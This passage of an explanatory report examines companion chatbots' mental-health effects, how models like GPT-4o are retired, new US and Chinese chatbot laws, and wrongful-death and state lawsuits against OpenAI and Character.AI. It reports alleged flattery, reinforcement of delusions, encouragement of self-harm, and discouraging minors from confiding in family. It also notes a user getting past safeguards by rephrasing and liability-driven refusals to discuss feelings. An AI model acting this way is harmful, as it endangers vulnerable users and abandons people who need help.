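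For 19 of the changes, the researchers used software to classify 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to adjust for events that affected Reddit more widely. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% after a change, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1% would have done so afterwards. The range of plausible values for suicidal thoughts included no increase.

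The type of change mattered more. Suicidal expression rose more when a change removed something the relationship depended on, such as the model itself or romantic conversation. The odds were 46% higher than after other changes, with a plausible range of 10% to 91%. Loneliness rose more when the company gave no practical help, though that estimate also had a wide range. When users got no advance information, there was no clear difference at first, but the odds of depressive posts then rose about 1.4% a day faster.

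These are changes in what communities wrote, not diagnoses. A classifier might mistake a post about a companion's "death" for a suicidal one, and a wave of new posts from upset users can raise the average without anyone's condition getting worse. Do and colleagues generally included a chatbot change only if users had reacted badly or lost access, so ordinary updates probably cause less distress. Still, the results are a reason for developers to plan practical help before removing a model and to have crisis support ready on the day.

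### Ways to withdraw a model

Removing a chatbot without notice ends users' exposure to it immediately, which matters if the model is actively endangering people. Advance notice gives users time to save conversations, tell a friend or say goodbye. In an experiment by Kim and others, cited by Do and colleagues, a warning before the end of an immersive AI conversation reduced feelings of loss, particularly among strongly attached people. But giving notice also keeps a faulty model in use for longer.

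In the invented figures below, each week of continued use seriously harms 10 people, but longer notice reduces the number harmed by losing the chatbot.

| Notice | Harmed by continued use | Harmed by the loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 week | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| 2 weeks | 20 | 55 | 75 |
| 6 weeks | 60 | 45 | 105 |

Two weeks' notice is best here. If each week of use harmed 40 people, immediate removal would be best. No developer has published estimates for either column, but the example shows why a single notice period cannot suit both a mildly flattering model and one that encourages suicide.

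Gradual limits, like Character.AI's, let people practise doing without the chatbot before it is withdrawn, but they could also leave people counting down the remaining time each day. No study has compared gradual limits with a fixed end date. Zhao and colleagues' trial of a two-week block offers little guidance, because the participants had volunteered and knew they would get their assistants back.

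Opt-in access to an old version lets users choose whether to keep using it. However, many of the most attached users are likely to opt in, so those who stay may be more vulnerable than those who leave. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, businesses and educational institutions can currently use some older models for a limited period while they adapt their work. Private subscribers do not get this period, even if they are grieving for a companion.

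OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available to programmers through its API after the retirement. But Wu notes that four days later OpenAI removed the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT, so the most recent version left was a snapshot from November 2024. Someone with the skill to rebuild a companion through the API might find that it behaved differently.

A company can also keep a chatbot's name and change its personality. Every user then gets the safety fix, including people who would never have chosen it. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 302 companion users imagined different improvements. Better language skills raised mourning only from 14 to 21 points, while an upgrade that let the companion love hundreds of other users raised it to 40. Users may therefore accept a more capable companion fairly easily if it treats them the same way. Making a companion less flattering or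 less romantic is harder, because that changes the relationship.

When a chatbot changes but keeps its name, people can also be unsure whether they have lost anything. Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed about 800 Reddit posts on the end of relationships with AI companions. Users who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to repair the companion, moving old chats to other services or looking for ways around new restrictions. One kept reloading archived conversations and called the result a "cyclical sequence of pain". People who had ended the relationship themselves found closure more often, though this may be because they were readier to leave. The researchers recommend giving users a clear ending that they have some say in, and helping them turn towards other people.

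Some smaller companies have helped users keep part of a product after it changed or closed. Inflection let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations when it shifted its focus to business customers. The maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, released software intended to preserve the robot's basic functions after its own service closed. Exported conversations can be a keepsake, but users can also draw on them to try again to restore the chatbot they lost.

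### Whether adults should be able to keep a model

Adults make choices that others consider unwise, and they know things about their own lives that a developer does not. OpenAI itself endorsed "treating adults like adults" in the notice announcing GPT-4o's retirement. Some of Lai's posters credited GPT-4o with easing anxiety or depression. Even if they were wrong about the cause, taking away something that helps a person cope can hurt them. A company that designed a warm personality and charged for access to it also bears some responsibility for users' attachment to it.

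The main argument against keeping GPT-4o is that it reinforced delusions or mania far more often than the newest models in Transluce's tests. A warning label is a weak remedy, because someone whose delusion the model has confirmed may no longer believe the warning. That person's satisfaction with the model is also poor evidence that it is safe. Maintaining an old model also takes staff and computing power that could go towards improving the one most people use.

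*Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. The warning is a reason not to let protest decide whether a model is withdrawn, but it cannot justify a removal on its own, since people would also protest at losing something that was good for them. The developer still needs evidence about the model's replies and their effects.

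One compromise is to close the old model to new users first. Replika did something similar when it restored erotic role-play only for people who had joined before February 1. Existing adult users could keep a model with moderate faults until an announced date, with current crisis safeguards, while nobody new became attached to it. This compromise would be hard to defend for a model that often encourages self-harm, and the argument that adults can choose for themselves does not apply to minors.

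Developers could also learn more from each retirement. If everyone is going to lose a model anyway, a company could randomly give some users two weeks' notice and others six, provided both periods were reasonably safe. Before and after the withdrawal, it could ask consenting users, including any who cancelled their accounts, about their loneliness, sleep and mood.

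## How laws and lawsuits affect releases

OpenAI chooses its own mental health tests and decides which scores are good enough for a launch. Laws and lawsuits are beginning to limit that freedom. A few rules apply before a release and require a developer to assess risks or hire an auditor. Most apply while people are using the chatbot and require notices, reminders and a plan for responding to a crisis. Lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt, but they can affect the next release because a company may change its product to avoid being sued again.

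### The first companion chatbot laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. California's first law on the subject, *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243; California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York column in this table is based on the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025).

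| Duty | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot is not human | At the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and always to known minors |
| Suggest a break | No | At least every three hours, to known minors |
| Have a crisis protocol | Detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service | Prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer the user to a crisis service, and publish the protocol |
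| Report to the state | No | Every year from 1 July 2027 |
| Who can sue | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Anyone injured by a violation, for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

SB 243 also requires companies to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and to take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions in chats with users they know are under 18. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the right to sue has drawn attention because damages could be large.

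New York and California define an AI companion differently. New York's definition covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It exempts those designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so OpenAI could argue that the law does not cover ChatGPT. California's definition covers systems capable of meeting a person's social needs. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says this probably includes some general assistants. California's definition fits how lonely people use ChatGPT better than New York's does, but it leaves companies less certain which products it covers.

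Neither California's SB 243 nor New York's law requires a developer to test a model before release. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required outside audits with a public summary, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the signed version does not. New York requires "reasonable efforts" to detect a crisis, but Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law doesn't define what is reasonable or what counts as expressing self-harm. A filter that catches only explicit statements might therefore comply, even though chatbots are more likely to miss hints.

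The annual reports that California will require from companies may also mislead. Companies will have to state how many crisis referrals they issued, but not how many crises they missed. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 users in crisis. One refers 9,000 of them to a helpline and the other refers 3,000. The second would report a third as many referrals and could look safer. False alarms would also distort the count.

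### California's new rules for children

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law in memory of Adam Raine. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. The text, published by CalMatters (2026), goes much further than SB 243 because it applies to the release itself.

Before offering a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot that children may use, a company must write a risk assessment. The assessment must summarise any tests for physical, financial and severe psychological harm, describe the methods, and name any outside experts who helped develop them. If the company used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. The company must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found. The law doesn't set a minimum score, so the company decides what score is good enough.

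A substantial modification is an update that "materially changes" how the chatbot functions or performs. It is unclear whether a change of personality would count. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so under this definition it might have concluded that the update needed no new assessment.

Push notifications and memory across conversations must be off by default for children. The default time limits are one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. If the company determines that a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent or connect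 the child directly to a crisis line.

After a serious incident, the company must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. It must also let outsiders report incidents to it.

Independent auditors will check compliance, but the first audits of existing chatbots are not due until 1 January 2029. The company chooses and pays the auditor, though it cannot make payment depend on the result. The lead auditor certifies the findings under penalty of perjury. The public sees only a high-level summary. The attorney general receives a longer summary and can demand the full report for cause. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including most makers of companion apps, are exempt from audits until 2032. California has separately adopted standards for AI audits, which the governor's office describes as the first in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts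 new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Under one audit rule, a company needs an extra audit before releasing an update only if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. A team under pressure to launch would therefore have a reason to choose tests that are unlikely to show such an increase.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Families can sue if a breach of the rules on crisis responses, default settings or chatbot behaviour harmed their child, but not over a missing risk assessment.

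The new law also appears to leave a gap, because it deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but their replacements do not start until July. SB 243's general crisis protocol remains in force throughout.

### How companies influenced the law

OpenAI supported the final bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). A coalition of other businesses had objected to an earlier version because it was about children but seemed to create duties towards adults as well, and because it defined harm too vaguely (CalChamber, *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119*, 2026).

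Lawmakers addressed some of these concerns. The earlier bill covered psychological harm that was "severe or reasonably foreseeable", while the law covers only harm that is both. Lawmakers also removed punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk to minors. These changes make the law's requirements clearer to companies, but make it harder to hold a company responsible for a danger the law doesn't list.

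Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), the bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that this could amount to a total ban for minors. No developer can prove that a language model will never produce a harmful reply, so the bill's effect would have depended largely on how courts read "foreseeably capable".

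### Rules in China and Colorado

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft barred providers from designing these services to replace social contact or create dependence. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave, and a guardian's consent before a minor could use emotional companionship services. It also required a person to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact if a user clearly expressed an intention to die by suicide.

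The draft also required providers to assess safety when they launched such a service or reached one million registered users, and to send the results to the provincial regulator. This would give the state a more direct role in releases than California's law does. The comment period closed on 25 January 2026, and the details may have changed since.

Colorado passed a chatbot law in 2026 that requires companies to estimate the ages of people using any publicly available conversational AI service. The state's attorney general released draft regulations in August, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age-estimation methods to satisfy both Colorado and California. Many other state laws protect minors only once a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, which gives companies less incentive to find out users' ages.

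### The main legal theories

Most lawsuits over chatbots and mental health rely on long-established legal ideas. A plaintiff who claims defective design argues that the product's design made it dangerous. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to show that the maker was careless. The Raine family argues that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

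Failure to warn means a maker did not tell people about a danger it knew or should have known about. For example, a parent who read only a notice that ChatGPT is an AI would not learn that its safety training may weaken in long conversations.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand described it with a formula in 1947. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

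B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. To use invented numbers, suppose a week of extra testing would cost $2 million and prevent a 5% chance of $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so skipping the test would be negligent. Courts consider more than this formula, and nobody can yet estimate P well for a new chatbot, but it shows why a cheap test is hard to justify leaving out.

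Under a theory called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself count as negligence. The theory appears in four of eight ChatGPT cases described in a court motion, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Plaintiffs may use it more often as more states pass chatbot laws.

Deceptive marketing claims suit state attorneys general because they concern what the company told consumers, and the state generally does not have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. In the other kinds of claim, causation is often the hardest part to prove. Studies rarely show whether a chatbot caused a particular person's crisis, but a civil jury can read that person's conversations and only has to find that the chatbot more likely than not caused it.

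### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 2024 to get ahead of Google and cut months of planned safety testing to one week. It also alleges that memory, humanlike language and constant validation made their son dependent on ChatGPT. That October, the family added a claim that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide before his death.

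OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. It also said that GPT-4o had undergone thorough mental health testing before release.

A chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous help in between, so the number of referrals does not settle the case. OpenAI's misuse defence is also weaker if the company could have foreseen that a distressed teenager would rephrase a request until the model answered. But a history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused the death.

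Both sides' accounts of the testing could be partly right. A company can test short conversations thoroughly in a week but still learn little about how a model behaves after months of daily use. Internal documents could show how long the tests lasted, which conversations they covered and whether anyone asked for more time.

A judge has since coordinated the Raine case with similar ones. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition covering 12 lawsuits, recommended San Francisco for the proceedings and paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 lawsuits. The court's *Order Re* (2026), on the petition for coordination, lists Raine among the cases. The order lets the cases share evidence and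 legal rulings but does not decide whether OpenAI did anything wrong. A California State Senate press release says that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT", which is the lawmakers' description rather than a court's finding.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with the company's characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment's free speech protections covered the chatbot's replies.

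In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. A claim that Character.AI failed to check users' ages is clearly about design, but a claim about one harmful sentence is harder to classify because the sentence expresses an idea and also results from training.

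The ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts. In January 2026, Garcia and families in several other states agreed to settle with the defendants on undisclosed terms. The settlement meant that no jury would decide whether the app was defective and no appeals court would rule on whether chatbot replies are speech. Other developers learned that such a case can survive an early motion to dismiss, but not which safeguards would have protected them.

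OpenAI has likewise failed to end a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, The Answer San Diego reports in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The suit alleges that ChatGPT validated the man's belief that his mother was spying on him.

### The lawsuits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states coordinated the suits and use the same lawyers, and long passages of the complaints are identical. Florida had sued in June.

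According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate human compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others, while OpenAI misled consumers about these risks. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged minors to reveal personal information and sometimes discouraged them from sharing it with family or friends, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*.

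If courts accept this theory, a developer may have to defend a model's warm personality as a design choice, even if no single reply broke the developer's rules. That could give the staff who test a model's tone more influence over a launch. But the theory will need limits, since sympathy can also help people in crisis. A court could look for evidence in the company's internal targets and A/B tests that it used warmth to prolong conversations.

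The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some of their demands would also restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values. The lawsuit could cost OpenAI a lot of money. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

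OpenAI responded to the eight states' lawsuit by citing its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. It also said it wanted rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This is a fair objection to setting standards through lawsuits, because a court order against OpenAI would not bind Character.AI or xAI. But the states can reply that existing laws on deceptive marketing already apply to every company.

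Bernard and Hendrix count five private suits against OpenAI in the same week. One is a proposed class action over the collection of children's data. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group that also helped bring the first cases against Character.AI, announced three others on 16 October. In one, the family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, alleges that months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that he could not have a good life. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say they are recovering from psychosis that ChatGPT caused. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect these cases to join the coordinated proceedings in San Francisco.

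### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, and how they test for harm before release and monitor for it afterwards. The agency can demand such information without accusing a company of breaking the law.

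In its inquiry, the FTC asked the seven companies for much of the information that system cards leave out, but it does not appear to have published a report on the answers, so outsiders still cannot compare the companies' testing. The inquiry did not require any company to change a product or delay a launch, though the FTC can use what it learns in later enforcement.

### Whether liability discourages testing

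A company that looks for harm creates records that plaintiffs can use. The Raine family, for example, can cite the 377 messages that they say OpenAI's system flagged, a count they would not have if the company had no classifier. In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Closer monitoring would make that defence harder to use.

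Not knowing about a risk does not reliably protect a company, however. A company can be negligent if it should have known about the risk, and the Raine family claims that rushed testing was part of the wrongdoing. Now that clinicians and outside evaluators have published tests for suicide risk and delusions, a developer that ran none of them would struggle to explain why. Legal risk is probably more likely to discourage research that goes beyond the usual tests, such as following heavy users for a year, because a company's lawyers might advise against a study that could find serious harm with no obvious remedy.

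Lawmakers could reduce this danger by limiting the use of voluntary safety research in court. US law already protects some confidential reports of medical errors so that hospitals can learn from them. The same protection for chatbot research could hide evidence from bereaved families, so it would be easier to justify if companies had to publish their findings and fix the problems they found. Required tests avoid part of the problem because a company cannot choose to stay ignorant. Adam's Law moves in this direction, but it lets each company design its own tests.

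Liability may also make chatbots less likely to talk to people in crisis. A chatbot that gives a helpline number and ends the conversation leaves little text for a lawyer to quote, whereas one that keeps talking for an hour, as many clinicians would prefer, has more chances to produce something harmful. A developer that thinks only about lawsuits could therefore choose the short reply even when the longer conversation would help more people.

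The new laws allow a chatbot to refer someone for help and keep listening. But Adam's Law also requires companies to prevent chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, and from trying to diagnose or treat children. A cautious company might respond by cutting off any conversation about feelings. Nobody has shown that legal concerns explain why ChatGPT asked teenagers fewer questions after its teen version launched, but regulators could ask auditors to check whether chatbots abandon conversations, as well as whether they give harmful replies.
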